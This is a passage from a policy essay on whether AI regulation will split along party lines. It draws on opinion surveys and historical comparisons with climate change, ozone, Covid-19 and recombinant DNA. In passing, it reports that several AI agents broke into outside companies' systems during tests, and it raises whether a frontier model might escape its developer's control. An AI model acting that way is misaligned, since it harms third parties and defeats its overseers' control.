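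People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, or about 56% of the time compared with 44%. This understates the preference, because in three sevenths of the pairs both proposals had the same aim. If people picked either of those half the time, they must have chosen safety in about 61% of the pairs where the aims differed:

(3/7 × 50%) + (4/7 × 60.5%) ≈ 56%

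The differences on the other two choices were only about a quarter as large, and they varied by country:

| Country | Safety or innovation? | Governments or firms? | National or international? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
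| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |

Contrary to their prediction, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people on the left did not favour government rules more than people on the right. Ideology didn't predict general support for regulating AI either. People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally had the strongest preference for safety.

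This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the American party gap is absent in other countries. The study measured ideology with questions about income equality, public ownership and the role of government, and didn't compare supporters of different parties. It also pooled all seven countries when testing the effect of ideology. Americans were about a seventh of the sample, so a 14-point gap between left and right in the United States would add only about 2 points to the pooled result if no other country had a gap. The invented proposals also included no party cues.

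*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a German telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023, grouping them by whether they intended to vote for a party of the left, the right or neither. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on voting intention and on whether people thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. The study can't show that parties shaped these views, because its model was built on the assumption that politics could influence opinions about AI but not the reverse. Still, together with the finding that Green supporters in Germany were especially keen on restricting AI, it suggests that the link between party and AI policy isn't uniquely American. Nobody has yet shown that this link is growing as AI improves.

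### Time to learn, or more to lose?

Several developments fit the hopeful view that gradual progress gives governments time to build institutions. After Bletchley, Britain and other countries set up institutes to test frontier models, and these formed an international network that the Paris Call's signatories now want to use. Europe added rules for general-purpose models before its AI law was finished. The September appeal came only two months after OpenAI disclosed its accident, and that speed would have been difficult without officials who already understood the subject.

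The other reading is that time adds competitors and makes waiting more expensive. Suppose a country can delay a new model for six months to reduce the risk of a disaster that would cost $50 trillion. If the model is worth $10 billion a year, the delay costs $5 billion and is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least 0.01 percentage points. If a later model is worth $1 trillion a year, the same delay costs $500 billion and has to cut the risk by at least 1 percentage point.

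Even if a later AI model is worth a hundred times as much as an earlier one, an agreement to delay it needn't be harder to reach, since it may also be a hundred times as dangerous. But the money is easy to see, while people can argue about the danger for years. Agreements are also harder to sustain with more competitors. If ten countries each create an equal share of the risk, one that delays alone bears the full cost of its delay and removes only a tenth of the danger. They would all do better to delay together, but if each independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all ten do is 35%, compared with 81% for two countries.

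The American refusal in Paris fits this reading, as does the EU's appeal to competitiveness, although the lack of standards would have caused trouble in Europe even without foreign rivals. The summit in Barbados fits both readings. Its participants wanted frontier models to stay under human control, but Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that they also asked for shared pools of AI chips. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build AI on its own terms. The demand is fair for countries that might otherwise depend on American or Chinese companies, but meeting it could also increase the number of governments whose agreement matters.

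I think the record so far supports the optimistic view on testing and sharing information, which require few sacrifices from countries, and the pessimistic view on limits that would slow a country down. The United States and China have agreed when neither had much to lose. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons might succeed for the same reason. A limit on how capable AI may become would be much harder to agree on, because each country would have to give up some of the advantage it is competing for.

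## Four earlier risks: climate change, ozone, Covid-19 and recombinant DNA

Governments have sometimes accepted expensive limits on an industry before its products caused a catastrophe. In 1987 they agreed to cut production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the US Senate approved the treaty unanimously. When governments tried to limit the gases that warm the climate, Americans eventually divided by party over whether the problem was real. Scientists had warned about both for years, so a slow danger doesn't always become a partisan issue.

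A fast-moving risk can also become partisan. Covid-19 divided Americans by party within weeks. Recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genes from different organisms, did not become a partisan issue, even though federal safety guidelines came only three years after the first gene-cloning experiment.

| | Stayed out of party conflict | Divided the parties |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Ozone depletion | Climate change |
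| Fast | Recombinant DNA | Covid-19 |

Three years is fast for a new technology, but it is much longer than a fast AI takeoff. Only Covid-19 moved at that speed.

### How climate change became a party issue

Global warming became major news in the United States in 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that it had already begun. Nine years later the parties still agreed about it. Dunlap (2008), in *Partisan Gap on Global Warming Grows*, gives Gallup's figures for 1997 and 2008, and Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* adds those for 2026:

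| Effects of global warming have already begun | Democrats | Republicans | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 46% | 47% | −1 |
| 2008 | 76% | 41% | +35 |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | +54 |

The gap grew by about 3.3 points a year between 1997 and 2008 and by about 1 point a year after that. Most of it therefore opened in eleven years, not much longer than some forecasts for an AI takeoff. But the previous nine years of publicity had produced no gap, so time alone can't have caused it.

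A lack of evidence didn't cause the partisan split over climate change either. The share of Republicans who knew that most scientists believed the planet was warming rose from 39% in 1997 to 56% in 2008, while the share who thought the news exaggerated the problem rose from 34% to 59%. The share who blamed warming mainly on human activity fell from 52% in 2003 to 42% in 2008 and 28% in 2026, when 90% of Democrats did. People who expect gradual AI progress to help assume that voters will learn from the evidence as it builds up, but Republicans became less willing to accept the cause of warming even as more of them learned what scientists thought about it.

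The gap is just as wide on what to do. In a March 2026 Pew survey, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more about climate change, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). The gap has been at least 51 points every time Pew has asked the question over the past ten years. In the 2026 polls on whether the government should regulate AI more, the partisan gap was between 13 and 24 points.

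### From 95–0 to party-line laws

In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution opposing any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would limit emissions from rich countries without also limiting those from developing countries in the same period (Voteview, *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205*). According to ProPublica, 54 Republicans and 41 Democrats voted for it.

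Senators agreed on what to reject, so Democrats who wanted a better treaty and Republicans who wanted none could both vote for the resolution. The Kyoto Protocol, finished that December, set binding targets only for richer countries and so did not meet the Senate's conditions. Bill Clinton never submitted it for ratification, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The Senate's 99–1 vote on state AI laws in 2025 is also hard to interpret, because senators with different aims could vote the same way.

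Congress finally passed a major climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022. Every Democratic senator voted for it, every Republican senator voted against it, and Vice President Kamala Harris broke the tie. In July 2025 Republicans undid much of it with a budget law that got no Democratic votes, and Vice President JD Vance broke the tie in the Senate.

The repeal was partial. According to the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025), new wind and solar farms can get the main clean electricity credits only if they begin construction before 5 July 2026 or produce power before 2028. Nuclear plants and other zero-emission sources have until 2033 to begin construction. Congress roughly halved the expected cost of a credit for manufacturing clean energy parts, and the Congressional Research Service reports that lawmakers also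 repealed three credits for electric vehicles. But Congress increased support for companies that capture and reuse carbon dioxide.

A party-line law lost much of its content in under three years. This is close to the pessimistic version of the two-rate model, in which opponents can undo laws quickly. But both parties used budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by a simple majority. A law requiring companies to test frontier models would probably not qualify, so it would usually need 60 votes to pass and 60 to repeal. The 2025 law is therefore a better guide to what could happen to subsidies for safety research than to what could happen to testing rules.

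### Who gave voters the signal?

In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) put more weight on what voters heard politicians say in ordinary news coverage than on the common explanation for climate scepticism, that fossil fuel companies and their allies spent decades misleading the public. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of scepticism from 1986 to 2014 and used software to track what news stories contained over the same period. Scepticism, including among Republicans, rose and fell with cues from party leaders, especially Democrats.

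This is likely because many Republicans moved the other way when they saw prominent Democrats demanding action on climate change. Correlation alone doesn't show causation, so Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans recruited online. The results further supported a causal effect.

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing climate change with evolution, another subject on which scientists agree. Conservatives who followed the news more were more likely to doubt climate change, but no more or less likely to doubt evolution. Political messages about climate change would explain this difference, but a general distrust of science would not.

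In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, Merkley and Stecula argue that there is "relatively little evidence" that the misinformation campaign had much direct influence on the public. But a company doesn't need to persuade voters if it can persuade politicians, whose statements reach voters through the news. The two explanations can both be true if industry influenced Republican leaders and voters responded to leaders on both sides. AI companies could divide the parties this way even if their advertisements change few voters' minds.

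If Merkley and Stecula are right, a famous Democrat who campaigns for AI safety could reduce Republican support for it, however good the arguments. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) points out that people rely on partisan cues most when they can't judge the science themselves. Few voters can judge whether a frontier model would try to escape its developer's control.

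### Ozone: a slow danger and a unanimous vote

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners, could damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. They based the warning on chemistry, and nobody had yet observed the damage. Many Americans still stopped buying sprays that contained CFCs, and in 1978 the government banned most of them. Falling sales made the chemicals less profitable, which weakened the industry's opposition and encouraged companies to look for replacements.

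British scientists reported in 1985 that the ozone layer over Antarctica had become much thinner. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the century. The US Senate approved the protocol by 83 votes to 0 on 14 March 1988, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467*.

Republican leaders could have opposed the ozone treaty. In 1987 Ronald Reagan's interior secretary reportedly suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses instead. But Reagan backed the treaty and praised the Senate's unanimous vote (Reagan Library, 1988). He also noted that the treaty would take effect only if at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption of the regulated chemicals, ratified it. This condition protected each country from bearing the costs almost alone. An agreement to delay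 dangerous AI models could include a similar condition, based on countries' shares of the world's computing power.

DuPont, the best-known CFC maker, also had a business reason to accept the treaty. Maxwell (1997) argues that CFCs were becoming less profitable just when companies had identified promising alternatives, so international rules offered DuPont and a few other producers new, more profitable markets. Because some companies stood to gain more than others, the industry did not present a united front.

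The treaty's later history helps test what had kept it bipartisan. In September 2022 the Senate voted 69–27 to ratify an amendment limiting hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs and spare the ozone layer but warm the climate (Matthew Daly, Associated Press, *Senate ratifies international climate deal on refrigerants*). The 1988 vote had been unanimous and this one was not, but at least 19 Republicans must have voted in favour, because Democrats and their allies held only 50 seats. Six weeks earlier, no Republican had voted for the Inflation Reduction Act.

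The same senators split much less over the amendment than over the 2022 act, even though climate change had been a partisan issue for years. The amendment affected a small industry that already had replacements to sell. The comparison is imperfect because the act also covered taxes and drug prices, but it suggests that a narrow AI rule with some industry support could pass after AI policy in general has become partisan.

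### Covid-19: a party gap within weeks

The United States confirmed its first Covid-19 case in January 2020, and Donald Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March. Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky surveyed 3,000 American adults from 20 to 23 March for *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes* (2021). They compared Democrats with Republicans, using a statistical model to adjust for age group, sex, race, marital status, income, education, state and type of county.

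| Behaviour | All adults | Democrats minus Republicans, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for information about Covid-19 | 55% | +19 points |
| Avoided contact with others | 66% | +17 points |
| Avoided gatherings | 77% | +12 points |
| Quarantined themselves | 36% | +12 points |
| Washed their hands more often | 85% | +9 points |
| Bought hand sanitizer | 41% | +8 points |
| Changed travel plans | 33% | +6 points |
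| Visited a doctor | 5% | No clear difference |

Party differences were usually larger than those between people with high and middle incomes, or between college and high school graduates. The party differences didn't consistently disappear after accounting for the news people followed, local deaths and local rules.

Some Democrats may have exaggerated their caution in surveys, and some Republicans their lack of it, because either answer could express party loyalty. But studies of people's behavior found a similar divide. *A tale of two pandemics* (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, 2023) combined smartphone location data with 13,334 survey responses collected from April 2020 to February 2021. The gap between the parties persisted through those ten months of visible danger, even among people at greater risk of dying from the disease.

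Early partisan cues about Covid-19 were unusually strong. Trump's administration compared the virus to seasonal flu as early as January, and he and conservative media openly disagreed with health experts. Gadarian and colleagues note that Republicans had been more worried about Ebola than Democrats were during Barack Obama's presidency. Which party worries more about a disease may therefore depend partly on who is president. Similarly, the party with more confidence in the government to regulate AI switched after Trump returned to office.

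The public split didn't stop Congress from acting quickly. On 25 March, two days after the survey ended, the Senate passed an economic relief bill worth about $2.2 trillion by 96 votes to 0. The survey had found no party difference on supporting businesses or restricting domestic travel. In an AI emergency, Congress might compensate people for lost income with little argument, even while voters disagree about whether the AI is dangerous.

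### Recombinant DNA: anger without party sides

In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned an experiment that could have put genes from a monkey tumour virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The scientist Robert Pollack phoned to object, and Berg postponed the work. By the summer of 1973 other researchers had used the new methods to make bacteria resistant to an antibiotic.

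On 26 July 1974, Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause certain experiments until they understood the risks. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone complied, although many scientists had protested. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume the experiments under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the meeting's recommendations into guidelines in June 1976.

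The guidelines matched precautions to the danger of each experiment. Low-risk work needed only ordinary good practice, while the riskiest required airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving. Some experiments also had to use bacteria weakened so that no more than about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, explains that these rules were binding only as a condition of NIH funding, though other federal agencies soon adopted them and most companies followed them voluntarily. Congress considered measures ranging from licences to a complete moratorium. Two major bills got through committee in 1977 and 1978, but neither reached the floor.

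The dispute over recombinant DNA was heated even though it didn't divide the parties. Fredrickson, who had headed the NIH, recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) an "angry struggle" among scientists, legislators and the public that lasted about five years. According to Time's *Doomsday*, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, who had long disliked Harvard, tried to halt the research there and warned that something like Frankenstein's monster could crawl out of a laboratory. A citizens' board studied the question, and the council then allowed the work under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

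Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) describes a similar fight in New York, where the legislature passed a restrictive bill in 1977. Biologists lobbied hard against it, and Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it as a threat to academic freedom. California's governor likewise vetoed the state's first frontier AI bill in 2024. Both governors were Democrats who sided with people who worked on the technology, and neither dispute followed party lines.

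(The National Library of Medicine's account states that none of the proposed legal controls became law. That is true of Congress, but Johnson found that several state and local governments had regulated the research, and Cambridge was one of them.)

The NIH relaxed its guidelines repeatedly as experiments turned out to be safer than scientists had feared. By July 1981 it had exempted work with the bacterial strain used in about 80% of studies. Agreement was easier to maintain because the rules became less burdensome as scientists learned more. Experience with AI agents has so far raised concern instead, since several have broken into outside companies' systems during tests.

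### What explains the outcomes better than speed?

Speed doesn't separate the partisan cases from the others, but four other factors do:

| Risk | Cost to ordinary people | Firms affected | Substitutes | Early signals from leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Low | A few chemical makers | Available fairly soon | Reagan backed the treaty |
| Recombinant DNA | Almost none | Hardly any yet | Weakened bacteria and safer laboratories | Mostly from scientists |
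| Climate change | High | Large, rich industries | Few and expensive at first | Leaders took opposite sides |
| Covid-19 | Very high | Most businesses | None at first | Trump contradicted health experts |

Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that Americans responded differently to ozone depletion and climate change because of how they saw the costs and benefits of each treaty. Magraw (2008) replies that Sunstein underestimates how different the problems are. Far more activities contribute to climate change, so limiting it requires far more changes, and governments may also act for reasons other than costs and benefits.

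Ozone and climate change also differed in the industries affected and the substitutes available, and an industry with a new product to sell has less reason to dispute the science. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) points out that CFCs mattered to only a few modest industries, while fossil fuels had no obvious replacement that was as concentrated and easy to move.

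But cost doesn't fully explain the partisan gaps in the Covid-19 survey. Washing one's hands more often is almost free, yet Democrats were 9 points more likely to do it. The gap was widest for looking for information, which costs little more, and among the narrowest for changing travel plans, which can be expensive.

Substitutes don't explain everything either. Solar and wind power became far cheaper after 2008, but the gap between the parties over whether warming had begun grew by another 19 points. Replacements for CFCs arrived before the parties had taken sides, while renewable energy became cheap after many voters came to associate it with one party.

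Signals from leaders fit these details better. They can explain why a party gap appears even on cheap precautions, and why the gap over climate change opened in one decade and not the decade before. But politicians are more likely to dispute a danger if the remedy would hurt their supporters or donors. Cost and industry money may therefore determine whether leaders disagree, which then determines how the public divides.

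### Where AI fits

AI's scores depend on the rule:

| Factor | Testing and incident reporting | A long pause or limit on capability |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to ordinary people | Low, closer to ozone | Possibly high, from lost or delayed benefits |
| Firms affected | A few very rich developers, with different interests | The same developers, plus suppliers and customers |
| Substitutes | The previous model, while the new one is tested | None for a company or country trying to stay ahead |
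| Early signals from leaders | Mixed in both parties | Mixed, with Trump against slowing down |

Testing rules resemble the ozone case in their cost and the availability of substitutes. A hospital that has to wait three months for a new model can keep using the old one. A long pause looks more like climate policy, because a growing number of people would lose something they wanted or already relied on. A ban on data centres falls in between, since it could deprive a town of tax revenue and jobs but spare its residents noise and higher electricity bills.

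Frontier AI developers are few, as CFC makers were, but they have money to match the oil industry and have already spent heavily on elections. They are divided over regulation, and a developer that can already pass strict tests might gain from a rule that its competitors would struggle to meet. DuPont was in a similar position in 1987, but it could profit from replacing CFCs, whereas no AI company has an obvious way to profit from a limit on what its own models can do.

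The recombinant DNA pause would be harder to repeat with AI. Berg's colleagues gave up a few months of research, and the NIH could withhold money from anyone who ignored its guidelines. Private investors pay for most frontier AI, so no public funder has the same power over it.

Party leaders' signals are the least settled factor. Trump's claim that AI safety warnings are a "hoax" resembles early Republican attacks on climate science, but several Republican senators have proposed AI safety bills. These few senators probably can't hold their party's position on AI if its later leaders oppose them, since even a presidential nominee seems not to have produced a lasting change on climate. In 2008 Dunlap wondered whether John McCain, a Republican presidential candidate who supported limits on emissions, would influence his party's voters. That year 41% of Republicans thought warming had begun,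 compared with 28% now.

### What four chosen cases can't show

The four cases show that a slow danger can stay out of party politics and that a fast one can enter it, but they don't show how often either happens, because they were picked to fill each box in the table of slow and fast risks. If 60 of 100 slow risks became partisan but only 20 of 100 fast ones did, slowness would triple the chance of a party divide, and it would still be possible to find an example for every box.

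The four cases also can't show which explanation is right. An irrelevant factor that was equally likely to be high or low in each case would have a (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16, chance of matching all four outcomes. Among four such factors, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − (15/16)⁴, or about 23%. The real factors also overlap, since an industry with no substitute to sell is likely to impose higher costs on its customers. Knowing the outcome also makes it easy to score a factor generously.

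The evidence is also stronger for climate change than for recombinant DNA. Dozens of polls measured the party gap on climate change, while the conclusion that recombinant DNA stayed out of party politics depends on the absence of a visible party fight. That absence is weaker evidence than a poll showing that Democrats and Republicans agreed.

Timing explains the outcomes as well as any of the four factors. Recombinant DNA and ozone, the two cases that stayed out of party conflict, date from the 1970s and 1980s, while the party gaps on climate change and Covid-19 opened after 1997. American politics was becoming more partisan over this whole period, so the Montreal Protocol might have divided the parties if scientists had discovered the ozone hole in 2015.

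### A check across 47 issues

Data on many issues can show how much party alignment normally grows over time. In *Partisans without Constraint*, Baldassarri and Gelman (2008) examined 47 questions from a long-running national survey between 1972 and 2004, on topics ranging from health insurance to defence. For each question, they calculated the correlation between respondents' opinions and their position on a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican. A correlation of 0 means party does not help predict opinion, and 1 means it predicts opinion perfectly.

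The average correlation was about 0.17 in the 1980s and rose by 0.05 per decade. For most issues, the estimated change was between −0.01 and 0.11 per decade. The rise was among the steepest for opinions on federal spending for the environment, while the correlation hardly changed for opinions on food stamps and social security.

In a simplified example with two equally large parties and half the population supporting a rule, a correlation of 0.17 means a 17-point gap between the parties, and a rise of 0.05 adds 5 points. A six-year AI takeoff would add 3 points to the gap at the average rate and about 7 at the top of the range. The climate gap grew by about 20 points every six years between 1997 and 2008.

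Time alone therefore does little to polarize a typical issue. A split as large as the one over climate change requires something more, such as leaders taking opposite sides. But the average could be a poor guide to AI, because the parties already had settled positions on many of the 47 issues, while opinion on a new issue can shift quickly once leaders take sides. The list probably also overstates how often risks become partisan, because pollsters stop asking about problems like recombinant DNA once the argument is over.

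Baldassarri and Gelman found that people's opinions on different issues had become only slightly more correlated. In 2004, 85% of Republicans either didn't call themselves conservative or had a non-conservative view on at least one of abortion, affirmative action and health insurance. Americans had mostly kept their views and sorted themselves into the party that better matched those views.

This means the gap on AI could widen without anyone changing their mind about AI. Suppose two parties each have 100 supporters, 50 of whom are worried about AI. Ten worried people then leave Party A for Party B because of its trade policy, and ten unworried people move the other way. Now 40% of Party A and 60% of Party B are worried, a 20-point gap.

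More recent research by the sociologist Austin Kozlowski and James Murphy suggests that opinions have begun to line up with one another too. Kozlowski described the finding in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *The American Public's Growing Ideological Sophistication*. If it is right, a view about AI could now become part of a party's usual set of opinions faster than the figures up to 2004 suggest.

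A widening gap between the parties isn't always a sign of lasting conflict, though. In *Was There a Culture War?*, Baldassarri and Park found that supporters of both parties had become more progressive on moral issues, with Democrats changing first and Republicans following at a different pace. The gap on such an issue can grow for years while both parties move in the same direction. Local officials' support for AI regulation, which rose in both parties after ChatGPT appeared, may have followed a similar pattern.
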